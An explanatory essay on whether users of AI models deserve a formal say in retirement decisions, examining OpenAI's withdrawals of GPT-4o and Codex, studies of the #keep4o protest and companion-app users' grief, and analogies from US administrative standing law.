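# Should the users of an AI model have a say in decisions to replace it?

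## What counts as replacing a model, and what would standing give users?

Companies that offer AI models to the public replace them often, and they alone decide when. OpenAI added a model called GPT-5.6 Sol to its chatbot, ChatGPT, in July 2026 and plans to withdraw it on 23 December that year. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported that fans of the model find its successor inferior. They can complain or cancel their subscriptions, but they lack standing, which is a recognised right to be heard by whoever makes the decision and to seek review of it afterwards. Electricity customers and radio listeners in the United States have won rights of this kind. Whether users of AI models should have one too depends first on what "replacing a model" covers, because a company can take away the model people knew without switching anything off.

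### The ways a model can change

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. Most users never hold them. The company runs the model on computers it controls, and people reach it through a consumer app such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets developers' software call the model. The company also adds other parts to the system. A system prompt gives the model written instructions before the user's first message. A setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers. A router, which is separate software, may choose which of several models handles a message.

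The simplest kind of replacement is retirement, which ends access to a model, often in the app first. On 13 February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT but left them in the API, where developers could still use them. OpenAI had already had one public dispute with users over GPT-4o. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, published by OpenAI, says that existing conversations moved to newer models. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are assistants they configure themselves. The date on which people lost access to GPT-4o therefore depended on how they used it.

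Retirement from the API is more final. OpenAI sorts its API models into three states: active, deprecated (still working, but with retirement announced) and shut down. When a model is shut down, so are the versions of it that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own data). Another company may sell access to the same model on a different timetable. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its cloud service, retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026 and moved customers on its standard service to GPT-5.1. OpenAI's own API is due to keep serving that version of GPT-4o until 14 January 2027.

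A company can also update a model and keep its name. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that in August 2026 the company changed GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary chat but not in Work and Codex, its products for office tasks and programming, so for a while two different models had the same name. Developers can protect themselves by calling a snapshot, a fixed and dated version, if the company has made one. OpenAI made no snapshots of GPT-4o's later versions. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that developers could reach the updated model through "chatgpt-4o-latest", a name that pointed to the latest version, but OpenAI removed it four days after retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The newest remaining snapshot dated from November 2024, so subscribers who moved to the API after that to keep using GPT-4o got an older version of it.

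Some changes to a model leave its weights unchanged. In January 2026 OpenAI rewrote the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational. That month it also cut the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning, and by mistake cut the "Extended" setting that users had chosen for harder questions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the running log of such changes, first described the 10 January cut on 4 February, when OpenAI restored the Extended setting. A new prompt or a shorter thinking time is a borderline case of replacement, because the weights stayed the same but users who relied on the longer reasoning no longer had it.

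Routing is the hardest change to notice. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had picked. Later that month, according to Wu, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. Usage limits can also cause routing. Paid users who reach their limit on one model may get a smaller one until the limit resets.

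### Who can see the change

How much a user can see depends mostly on how they reach the model.

| Change | Person using the app | Developer using the API |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement from the app | The name leaves the menu; old chats continue on a successor | No change |
| Retirement from the API | Nothing, unless a product they use runs on the model | An email, a notice in the documentation and a machine-readable date; then requests fail or go to a successor |
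| Update under the same name | A release note, for those who look | The same for a moving name; no change for a snapshot |
| New system prompt or thinking time in the app | A release note, sometimes weeks late | Usually none, since developers write their own instructions |
| Routing in the app | ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks | Usually none, since the software names the model it calls |

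Developers are much better informed than other users, though even they need to read carefully. Microsoft's documentation uses "Deprecated" for a model that still works for existing customers, but its API uses the same word for a model that is no longer available. Free users of ChatGPT get the least information. In August 2026, OpenAI changed the default model for all of them at once.

None of these people decides anything about the model itself. Microsoft's customers can refuse an automatic upgrade, but their deployment then stops working on the retirement date, which Microsoft does not extend for anyone.

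### Six levels of participation

Giving users "a say" could mean giving them standing, something weaker, such as notice, published reasons or a chance to comment, or something stronger, such as a binding vote or a veto.

Notice is the least a company can offer users. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI posted a note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, with the date on which it would remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT and a short list of exceptions. The note gives no reason. A user who reads it can only prepare for the change.

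When a company publishes its reasons for retiring a model, users can dispute them. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire two older models, o3 and GPT-4.5, from ChatGPT because few people used them and it wanted to serve its newer models better. A user could reply that those few people might depend on the models heavily, or ask for the usage figures, but OpenAI would not have to answer.

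A chance to comment at least lets users put their arguments to the people who decide while they can still change their minds. OpenAI gathered public input on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and revised several passages in September 2025 in response. But the company chose the subject, which was model behaviour in general, not whether to replace a particular model. People who comment also have no further role in the decision after they submit their comments.

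Standing lets a person stay involved in a case. According to a US Department of Justice brief, interested persons can become parties to a proceeding before the federal power commission under the Federal Power Act, which governs hydroelectric dams and interstate electricity. A party can ask the commission to rehear the case and can then take it to an appeals court. Outsiders who join this way, called intervenors, can usually submit evidence and question witnesses. An intervenor may still lose, but unlike with a comment, the decision-maker has to deal with the intervenor's evidence, knowing that someone else may check how well it did so.

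A binding vote would let users make the decision themselves. Facebook tried this between 2009 and 2012, promising to follow a user vote on its policies if 30 percent of active users took part. A vote can leave some users with less influence than standing would. Suppose one user in a thousand depends heavily on an old model and the rest would like the computing power spent on a new one. The dependent users might persuade a tribunal with good evidence, but they would lose a vote with high turnout.

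A veto lets a user or group of users block the change regardless of what everyone else wants. No ChatGPT user has one, and the closest equivalent is a copy of a model's weights. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep running those models whatever OpenAI later decides. This has little effect on other users because it covers only the holder's own copy.

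The more demanding arrangements depend on the simpler ones. A right to a hearing, for example, is of little use for changes that users cannot detect. Nobody could have contested the January cut in thinking time before OpenAI made it, or for three weeks afterwards, because OpenAI's release notes did not mention it.

### Standing in court and standing before an agency

American law uses "standing" for two rights. The stricter is the right to sue. A plaintiff in federal court must show that they have a concrete injury, that the defendant's conduct caused it, and that a ruling could remedy it. These tests come from the Constitution, which limits federal courts to real disputes.

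The looser right is to take part in a government agency's proceeding. Agencies are not courts, so the constitutional limit on who can sue does not bind them. The D.C. Circuit confirmed in *Envirocare of Utah, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1999) that agencies may admit people who could not have sued. Georgetown Law's *D.C. District Court Announces Standard for Administrative Standing* likewise describes the threshold for an "interested person" in an agency proceeding as lower than that for a plaintiff.

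A looser test can still exclude people, as it did in *Envirocare*. Envirocare ran a licensed disposal site for radioactive waste. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed two rivals to take in waste from elsewhere, Envirocare asked for a hearing, complaining that they faced easier rules than it had. The statute entitled any person "whose interest may be affected" to a hearing, but the Commission refused. It held that a competitor's lost business was not the kind of interest the law protected, and it worried that competitors would use hearings to delay one another. The court upheld the refusal, even though it assumed that Envirocare could have met the test for suing. It noted that competitors could still petition in writing or file arguments in other people's cases.

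In that part of the ruling, the judges deferred to the agency's reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so a court facing a new statute would now have to interpret it for itself. But a body that hears cases can still define whose interests count, and can write the definition to exclude people who mainly want delay.

Standing before an agency is a closer comparison for AI users than standing in court. A lawsuit usually comes after the decision, and a user would have to show that losing a familiar model is an injury a court recognises. Users who want a model kept need to be heard earlier, and on a wider range of interests. But the comparison has a large gap, because OpenAI can retire a model without a regulator's approval. An electricity company often needs that approval, so its customers already have a proceeding to join. Somebody would have to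 create such a proceeding before AI users could have standing in it.

### A say before the decision, a remedy after it

Consulting users is different from compensating them. A company could refund everyone who lost a model without having consulted any of them, or hold a careful hearing and then offer those users no compensation.

Remedies vary in how much of the loss they repair. A refund returns users' money but doesn't restore the model. Legacy access, meaning continued use of an old model after a new one has become the default, gives users more time. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a switch that lets those customers keep selected older models for a limited transition. OpenAI also tells developers that some of them may be able to arrange dedicated computing capacity and keep a model past its shutdown date. Releasing the weights would be the most complete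 remedy for people able to run them, but it is also the only one the company cannot reverse, which matters if the model turns out to be harmful.

Wu provides some evidence of which of these things users want. Wu collected 61,846 public posts on the social network X with the hashtag of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, and used a language model to sort them by what users asked for. Users made an explicit demand in 27,560 of the posts. In 46 percent of these, they wanted the company to disclose and explain its changes, respond to users or take responsibility for the effects. In about 42 percent, they wanted access restored or maintained, and in about 20 percent, they wanted more control over which model they used, including the ability to refuse a switch. They asked for preservation of old versions, open weights or similar routes to independent use in under 4 percent, and for compensation or other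 specific redress in about 1 percent.

These are the views of committed campaigners. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, nearly ten posts each. Wu had not yet tested how reliably the model sorted the demands, but sorting errors are unlikely to explain the gap between 46 percent and 1 percent. The campaigners cared about how OpenAI treated them and about keeping the model, and hardly at all about money. On their treatment, much of what they wanted was published reasons and a reply, which a company could provide without granting anyone standing.

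### Three questions for any scheme

Giving users standing would require deciding who counts as a user. OpenAI says a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and they range from daily subscribers to people who have typed one question without signing in. Developers are users too, and so are the customers of a developer's product, who may not know which model it runs on. The definition matters, as older law shows. According to *The Law of Administrative Standing and the Public Right of Intervention*, American broadcast regulators for a long time admitted parties to licence cases only if they claimed economic harm or electrical interference, which excluded people who merely listened. The number of users is an easier problem than the definition, because a users' association could appear in place of a million individuals. Haskell and Rahman (2025) explain in *Public and Administrative Law 2025* that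 an association can already have standing in American courts on behalf of its members, if the members would have it themselves and the case fits the association's purpose.

Whether a change triggers a hearing probably has to depend on how much it affects users, and preferably the company would not be the only one measuring that. OpenAI's release notes record nine changes to what ChatGPT users received between 10 January and 16 March 2026, counting retirements, same-name updates, the new system prompt and the adjustments to thinking time. One of them reduced how often the model ended answers with teasers. Holding a hearing on each change would be unreasonable. But a rule that covered only retirements would miss routing and same-name updates, so a company could easily avoid hearings by changing the model and keeping its name.

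Users' objections could be heard by the company, a panel it funds, a regulator or a court. The company could review them fastest and knows the most about costs and risks, but it would be reviewing its own decision. A panel that the company funds but cannot overrule would be more independent, provided the company agreed to be bound by its rulings. A regulator could compel the company to produce its usage figures and safety findings, but would need a statute and staff who understand the models. The choice also affects what a review can achieve, since a panel inside the company can ask it to reconsider, while a regulator or a court might be able to order it to do so.

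## What happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o?

OpenAI has tried twice to take GPT-4o away from ChatGPT users. It backed down within days in August 2025 but went ahead in February 2026, although by one count the second protest was larger. Both times, users could object only by complaining or cancelling their subscriptions, so the case gives some idea of how much they can achieve by those means alone.

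### Removal and return in August 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and, by Wu's count, kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 it released GPT-5, made it the default and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. During the launch broadcast, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

Complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost at once. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes two kinds of loss. Some users found that their workflows had broken, or suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper models. Others missed GPT-4o's personality, including one who said, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. The two groups overlapped. The software developer Simon Willison highlighted a comment from a user who didn't need a stronger coding model but relied on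 GPT-4o for creative collaboration, role-play and other long conversations, where its manner was part of what made it useful for work.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Reddit with "ok, we hear you all on 4o", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026). By Sunday 10 August he had said the model would return. He also wrote on X that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on in their work had been "a mistake".

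OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Altman said OpenAI would consider how many people used it when deciding how long to keep it. He also promised notice before any future retirement, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*. The campaigners quote the promise as "plenty of notice".

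### Retirement in February 2026

The protesters, who had gathered under the hashtag #keep4o, continued their campaign after the model came back. Over the autumn they had some reason to think it was safe. In the *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026), the campaigners recall Altman telling a livestream audience in late October that OpenAI had no plans to end GPT-4o. In November OpenAI set a date for removing one version of the model from its API. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, a spokesperson stressed that the date applied only to the API, and OpenAI had announced none for ChatGPT.

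Neither statement ruled out withdrawing the model later. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. After the August dispute, Platformer had argued for at least several months' notice, except where a model risked catastrophic harm. Altman had never specified how many days' notice counted as "plenty", so OpenAI was free to decide that 15 were enough.

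In its announcement, OpenAI gave two main reasons for retiring GPT-4o. First, it believed it had addressed the concerns that led it to restore the model in August. OpenAI said it had done so because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming, and because they liked GPT-4o's warmth. It had since used that feedback to build GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and had given users controls over ChatGPT's tone. Second, nearly everyone had moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI added that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use.

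OpenAI did not list safety among its reasons, although The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reported that a support group had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. If safety was also a reason, users could not dispute it, because OpenAI had not mentioned it.

OpenAI said little more before the retirement date. On 6 February Altman appeared on a live podcast, where the host told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in. According to Fortune's Quiroz-Gutierrez, Altman did not directly discuss the retirement, but said that people now had to worry more about relationships with chatbots. When Fortune asked for comment, a spokesperson referred the magazine to the announcement. OpenAI retired the model on schedule.

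### How many people is 0.1 percent?

OpenAI based much of its case on the 0.1 percent figure, but its announcement did not include the numbers needed to check it. Some press accounts converted the percentage into a number of people. AI Newspaper Today's *The #Keep4o Movement*, for example, calculated 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or roughly 800,000 people.

That calculation probably mixes daily and weekly figures. OpenAI gave the share of users who chose the model each day, which most naturally means a share of the people who use ChatGPT on a given day. Fewer people use it on a given day than over a week, so 800,000 is probably too high. The figure would be right if OpenAI had divided each day's GPT-4o users by its weekly total, but the company did not say that it had.

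Quiroz-Gutierrez used an estimated daily total of 100 million users and got about 100,000 people. This method is better, but 100 million is slightly too low to be consistent with 800 million weekly users. Everyone in the weekly total is active on at least one of the seven days, so the average daily total must be at least a seventh of it, or about 114 million. If the weekly figure is right, between 114,000 and 800,000 people chose GPT-4o on an average day. The number who used it at least occasionally must have been higher, since someone who opened it only on Sundays isn't counted on the other six days.

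The campaigners had a different complaint, that OpenAI's own decisions had pushed the percentage down. Free users had not been able to select GPT-4o since August, but OpenAI's wording suggests that it counted them among the users who were not choosing it. If one user in twenty paid (an invented figure), 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could have selected GPT-4o.

Campaigners also blamed the default model. In their February 2026 petition, *Save GPT-4o*, they wrote that ChatGPT had for months been switching them to versions of GPT-5, so they had to change back by hand each time. In their press release, they also blamed OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations to other models, and accused the company of leaving faults in GPT-4o unfixed to drive people away.

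The point about paid access seems right, and it is hard to see how OpenAI could dispute it. The default is a weaker argument for keeping the model. It would have lowered the count, but mainly by leaving out people who did not care enough to switch back. The effect of routing depends on what OpenAI measured. If it counted people who selected GPT-4o in the menu, routing made no direct difference, but if it counted conversations that GPT-4o answered, it missed some people who had asked for the model and got another. The accusation about unrepaired faults comes without evidence.

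Even after a generous correction, only a small minority of users used GPT-4o. But Altman had said in August that OpenAI would consider usage in deciding when to withdraw the model. In the following months, OpenAI controlled the default, the menu and who could see GPT-4o in it, so the company was measuring demand under conditions it had set.

### What two studies found about the campaigners

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined the first protest using the English-language posts on X that used the #keep4o hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025, a total of 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read all the posts and found signs of attachment to GPT-4o as a companion in about 27 percent and of dependence on it as a working tool in about 13 percent. Six percent showed both and are counted in each figure. Well over half the posts fitted none of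 the study's ten categories.

Lai also suspected that the loss of choice had turned private grievances into a campaign about rights. To test this, Lai used a computer to search every post for two lists of phrases. One list was about lost choice, and its phrases were graded as mild ("suddenly changed"), explicit ("no option") or coercive ("forced"). The other was about rights, consent and user control. Of the posts with any lost-choice phrase, 27.7 percent also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 percent of the rest, a risk ratio of 1.85 (95 percent confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). For posts with explicit or coercive phrases, the ratio was 2.05 (1.42 to 2.97). The language of grief and friendship showed no clear link with lost choice, with a ratio of 1.12 (0.64 to 1.96) for posts with explicit or coercive phrases.

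The ratio of 2.05 depends on only 72 posts with explicit or coercive phrases. Of the 41 with explicit phrases, 14.6 percent mentioned rights, no higher a share than elsewhere. The whole difference comes from the 31 posts with coercive phrases, 16 of which mentioned rights.

The phrase list also caught only about one in eight of the posts that Lai's two researchers, who graded every post by hand, had put in the top two grades for lost choice. The two lists are close in meaning, too. Lai gives "removed without consent" as an example of coercive language and "consent" as an example of rights language, so part of the link may come from shared vocabulary. Lai calls the results associations, but elsewhere describes the loss of choice as a key catalyst of the protest, which is more than this design can support.

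The campaigners went much further, writing in their press release that Lai had proved the uprising to be mathematically predictable, and that a user whose agency is violated is twice as likely to join it. Every post in the sample came from someone already using the campaign's hashtag, so the study cannot show what makes people join.

Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts, and is the source of the earlier figures on users' demands. It covers posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to the end of March 2026. Wu left out replies and had GPT-4o mini sort the rest. About 57,400 posts had enough text to interpret, and 40 percent of those gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to the changes. A single post could count under two reasons.

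| Reason | Share of the 22,879 posts that gave one |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| GPT-4o's style and the quality of its responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25% |
| Personalised support and a shared working history | 11% |

In both studies, attachment is much more common than practical dependence. This may reflect who posts under a campaign hashtag as much as who used the model. A person who lost a companion has more to say in public than a person who lost an editing tool and replaced it in an afternoon.

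Some of the reasons also involved a disagreement with OpenAI that could have been examined. OpenAI said its newer models now offered what people had liked about GPT-4o. More than a quarter of the posts that gave reasons relied on the view that the newer models, or other alternatives, did not.

In 46 percent of the posts that made a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to account for its decisions, and in 42 percent they wanted access. In about 21 percent, they asked OpenAI to stop or reverse interventions in the model's behaviour, such as routing and new restrictions. Only 12 percent included a request for a fairer transition, with proper notice, time to migrate and an adequate substitute. In 13 percent, users objected to how people described them, for instance as addicts or fake accounts. They had some reason to object, since an OpenAI employee had written on X in November 2025 that he hoped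 GPT-4o "dies soon".

The campaign was less focused on access than its name suggests. Wu counted 5,132 posts that demanded only access and 15,947 that made only other demands. From this Wu concludes that users should have a clear procedural role before major changes, partly because they know things about how a model is used that a company's tests miss. The point about users' knowledge is reasonable, but the posts do not fully support the conclusion, because none of Wu's categories is a demand for a hearing or a review.

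Wu has checked the sorting of the posts by reason, but not yet by demand. Five language models and one human researcher independently sorted the same 200 posts. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the researcher's agreement with the majority of the models ranged from 0.52, for personalised support, to 0.80, for the lack of a replacement. That is good enough to trust the rough order in the table, but not gaps of a point or two. The 46 and 42 percent for the demands are therefore less reliable than the figures for the reasons, and it is uncertain which demand was more common.

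### The campaign since the retirement

In the press release, issued three days before the retirement, the campaigners demanded that OpenAI restore access in ChatGPT, release the text-only weights of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to the public, and provide a signed apology from its leaders for broken promises, silent routing and mockery by staff. If OpenAI did not agree by the end of 12 February, they would cancel their subscriptions together the next day. They also called on a Senate committee and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, to investigate. Meanwhile, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some users were trying to keep the model going by building their own versions through the API.

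The main petition, which asks OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT, had passed 22,000 signatures by five days after the retirement (Gizmochina, *Over 22000 sign petition to save GPT-4o as OpenAI retires popular model*, 2026). Petitions with more specific demands attracted far fewer. *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o*, which proposed a "Legacy Access" switch for paying users, collected 1,196 signatures. *Open Source GPT-4o*, which asked for the model's weights and for its recognition as assistive technology under American disability law, had 1,234 the day after the retirement (Damore, *Open Source GPT-4o Petition*, 2026).

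The fullest account of the months since then is *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). On 28 February, more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. They brought placards and several hundred paper cranes, and put up messages from users about how GPT-4o had helped them in daily life.

At the end of July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation published an open letter asking OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under the Apache 2.0 licence, which would let anyone use and modify the model. The coalition pointed out that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a low risk in cybersecurity, biology and autonomous action in its own safety report. But that report dates from August 2024, seven months before the version the coalition wanted. If OpenAI was not ready to decide about release,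 the coalition asked it to at least promise publicly not to delete the model.

On 7 October a long-standing campaigner who posts as BlueBeba proposed a general policy for retired models. Under it, OpenAI would publish the weights but keep the training data, internal tools and training methods private, and would have no duty to continue running the model.

By 11 October the main petition had 23,930 signatures, an increase of fewer than 2,000 since February. *Save GPT-4o*, which also asks for the weights, had 472. As QbitAI observed, the campaigners were asking for less and less, first for GPT-4o to return to the menu and eventually for OpenAI not to erase it. QbitAI reported that OpenAI had not responded by 11 October.

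### Why protest worked only once

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Lai applies this distinction to GPT-4o and argues that exit meant little to the most attached users. They thought of their companion as existing only in GPT-4o, on ChatGPT, so a rival's chatbot could not replace it and they had to rely on voice.

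Users' protests the previous August won subscribers about six more months of access to GPT-4o. The protest against the model's retirement in February failed, but apparently not because it was smaller. By Wu's count, #keep4o posts peaked around the retirement, at a higher level than in August, although in August the hashtag was new and much of the anger was on Reddit.

OpenAI's position had changed more. In August it had removed ChatGPT's default model overnight, upsetting many customers at once. By January most of them had switched to other models. OpenAI had also prepared an answer to each of the August complaints: it had given some notice, added settings for warmth and tone, and could cite a usage figure. The most likely explanation is that it had far fewer customers to lose, though this is a guess, because OpenAI made the decision in private.

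The August victory also gave users very little basis for challenging the retirement in January. Altman had promised notice without saying how much. He had named usage as the test without giving a threshold, and users couldn't check the result. Users had real evidence about whether the newer models were an adequate substitute, but OpenAI decided that question alone. A hearing might well have ended in the same retirement, since few people were using GPT-4o on any reading of the numbers. But someone could have asked OpenAI what share of its subscribers chose the model, and whether keeping it for two more months would have cost much.

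Complaining also helped some users more than others. OpenAI credited the August reversal to feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", and it restored the model only for paying subscribers. People on the free plan lost GPT-4o on 7 August 2025 and did not get it back. A few users also posted far more than the rest, with the ten most active accounts in Lai's sample writing 28 percent of the posts and more than half of the accounts posting only once.

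## What do users lose, and does the loss entitle them to be heard?

Some of the people who protested the removal of GPT-4o had work to redo, and others were grieving. A newer model can make up for some of these losses within days and for others hardly at all. This difference affects whether notice or a refund is enough, or whether users also have a claim to be heard before the company decides.

### Working methods, fine-tuned models and research

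People who use one model for months learn its habits, collect prompts that work, and find out which answers need checking. Lai describes users who had built their workflows around GPT-4o in this way, including one who relied on it in a creative business and called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". *Restore 5.1 in ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's forum, made a similar complaint about the loss of GPT-5.1.

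These users can usually rebuild what they had by rewriting their prompts for the successor. This takes time, but with enough notice they can do it before the old model is retired. Notice helps much less if the successor is worse at the task.

Customers who have fine-tuned a model have more to replace. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of one base model, and the adjustments do not work on another. When the base model is withdrawn, the customer still has the training examples but must pay for new training and test the result again. Embeddings, the lists of numbers models produce so that software can sort or search texts by meaning, cause a similar problem because those from different models are not comparable. A reader commenting on AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* pointed out that a business forced to change models might have to reclassify everything,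 even if the old model was good enough.

Researchers can lose the means of checking a result. OpenAI had offered Codex, a model for writing computer code, as a free "limited beta" since 2021. On Monday 20 March 2023, it announced that it would end support by Thursday. AI Snake Oil searched for papers with "Codex" in their abstracts and found 96, probably an undercount because the search covered only one repository. If another team repeats an experiment from one of these papers on a newer model and gets a different result, it cannot tell whether the paper was wrong or the models differ.

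OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo as a replacement for Codex. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* said the substitute was probably better at coding. That was good for some programmers, but it didn't help anyone repeating an experiment, because they need the same model with the same faults.

Researchers disagreed about who was to blame. In a Twitter thread started by jkronand (2023), one person feared that research outside the big companies would become extremely difficult. Another remarked sarcastically that nobody could have foreseen a third party shutting down its closed API, and told academics to use open-source software. The European Open Source AI Index later drew the same lesson, and *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023) cited the three days' notice of the shutdown as a warning about proprietary systems.

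In response, OpenAI promised to keep Codex available through a programme for researchers. AI Snake Oil objected that the company would decide who counted as a researcher and had promised access only "for a limited period of time". The concession still suggests that OpenAI could have kept the model running for this group from the start. OpenAI could also have used the same simple search to find the 96 papers before the announcement.

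### Losing a companion

Soulmate, an app in which people created and talked to AI companions, closed in September 2023 with about a week's notice. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, saw users discussing the closure online and asked them to describe the experience in their own words. Fifty-eight did. In *Deletion, departure, death*, Banks (2024) found that most of them had a complex emotional and technical experience, which they described as a metaphorical or literal death. Most coped by saving the companion's persona so that they could recreate it on another platform.

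Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* reports that Soulmate users told Banks their feelings about the connection were real even if the companion was not. Syracuse University describes a few users as disappointed and others as deeply distraught. Because Banks recruited volunteers through a forum, the study is good evidence of what the loss can be like, but not of how many Soulmate users felt it.

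The most detailed figures come from Replika, a companion app whose users could pay for erotic role-play. On 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide, without warning users. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject". On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

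For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues collected 12,793 posts made on Reddit's Replika forums in January and February 2023. Before the change, users wrote about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day. Afterwards, they wrote about 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day. Posts with phrases that suggest mental-health problems, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 (0.13 percent) to 63 (0.65 percent). The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the time of year and updates in general are unlikely to explain the increase.

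The increase in distress is harder to interpret than the increase in anger. Sixty-three posts is a small number, and the people posting after the change may have differed from those posting before it. The researchers also read 100 posts related to serious mental-health problems. Only 34 explicitly described such problems, though 32 of those blamed the changes to Replika.

The same researchers surveyed 120 Replika users about how they would feel if Replika and other things ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale of mourning, respondents gave Replika 64, a favourite brand 47 and a pet 75. They expected losing a favourite app or car to disappoint them about as much as losing Replika, but they expected to mourn Replika more. The researchers recruited respondents through Replika's official forums, so they were probably keener on the app than most users.

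An experiment avoided some of these problems by assigning 320 users of companion apps at random to imagine different updates. In some versions the companion turned cold and rejected the user, and in others it stayed the same. Half the users also read that they could return to the old companion. Their average mourning scores, out of 100, were:

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
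| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turned cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to return reduced mourning after a bad change by about a quarter. It seems to have made people slightly more uneasy when nothing had changed, perhaps because they suspected that something had. In another experiment, with 302 users, people who imagined that their companion had only become better at understanding language scored 21, compared with 14 for no change. Users may therefore feel some loss even when a company replaces a model with a better one, although the scenarios were imaginary and the difference was small.

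*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 30 changes to AI companions on 19 platforms. For 19 of these changes, it analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after, using three unrelated forums to account for general trends. Signs of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose when a change began, and the language of grief became more intense. Several kinds of distress increased more when users lost something that had supported the relationship, and when the company provided no practical help, such as a way to export conversations.

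These effects are probably larger than those of an average update, because Do and colleagues included a change only if it completely cut off access to a companion or there was a record of users reacting badly. They also measured language across whole forums, so they cannot say what happened to any individual.

Deep attachment is far from universal, even among users of companion apps. In an MIT survey of 404 regular users, reported by Scientific American, 12 percent said they were drawn to the apps to cope with loneliness, and 14 percent used them to discuss personal issues and mental health. Users who do grieve for a model may get little sympathy. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) contrasts their position with ordinary bereavement, which other people recognise as a real loss, and notes that retirement separates every user from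 a model at once.

### Reliance that the company encouraged

A serious loss does not by itself give anyone a right to be heard. People suffer when a favourite café closes, but the owner does not have to consult them. AI may differ because some AI companies worked to make people depend on their products.

Companion apps provide the clearest examples of design that encourages attachment. Claire Boine, a law researcher who tried Replika, told Scientific American that within two minutes of downloading it, she received a message saying it missed her and offering a selfie. The apps also delay some replies at random, because irregular rewards keep people coming back. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) calls such design emotionally manipulative. The #keep4o movement similarly accused OpenAI of spending millions teaching people to trust GPT-4o and then treating their trust as a psychiatric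 problem.

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a good reply to arguments of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose you lend your bus to a group of people for a year while you are abroad, and they organise their lives around it. When you come back, they claim a say in what happens to the bus because your decision will affect them so much. Nozick thought the claim had no merit. The loan had made them better off, which was why they came to depend on it.

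But the borrowers in Nozick's example knew when the owner would return, and the owner had not designed the bus to make them grow attached to it. Users of GPT-4o learned its end date only two weeks before the retirement. A company that announced at launch how long it would keep a model could use Nozick's reply much more convincingly. OpenAI came closer to this with Codex, since "limited beta" is at least a warning, but that does not excuse giving three days' notice.

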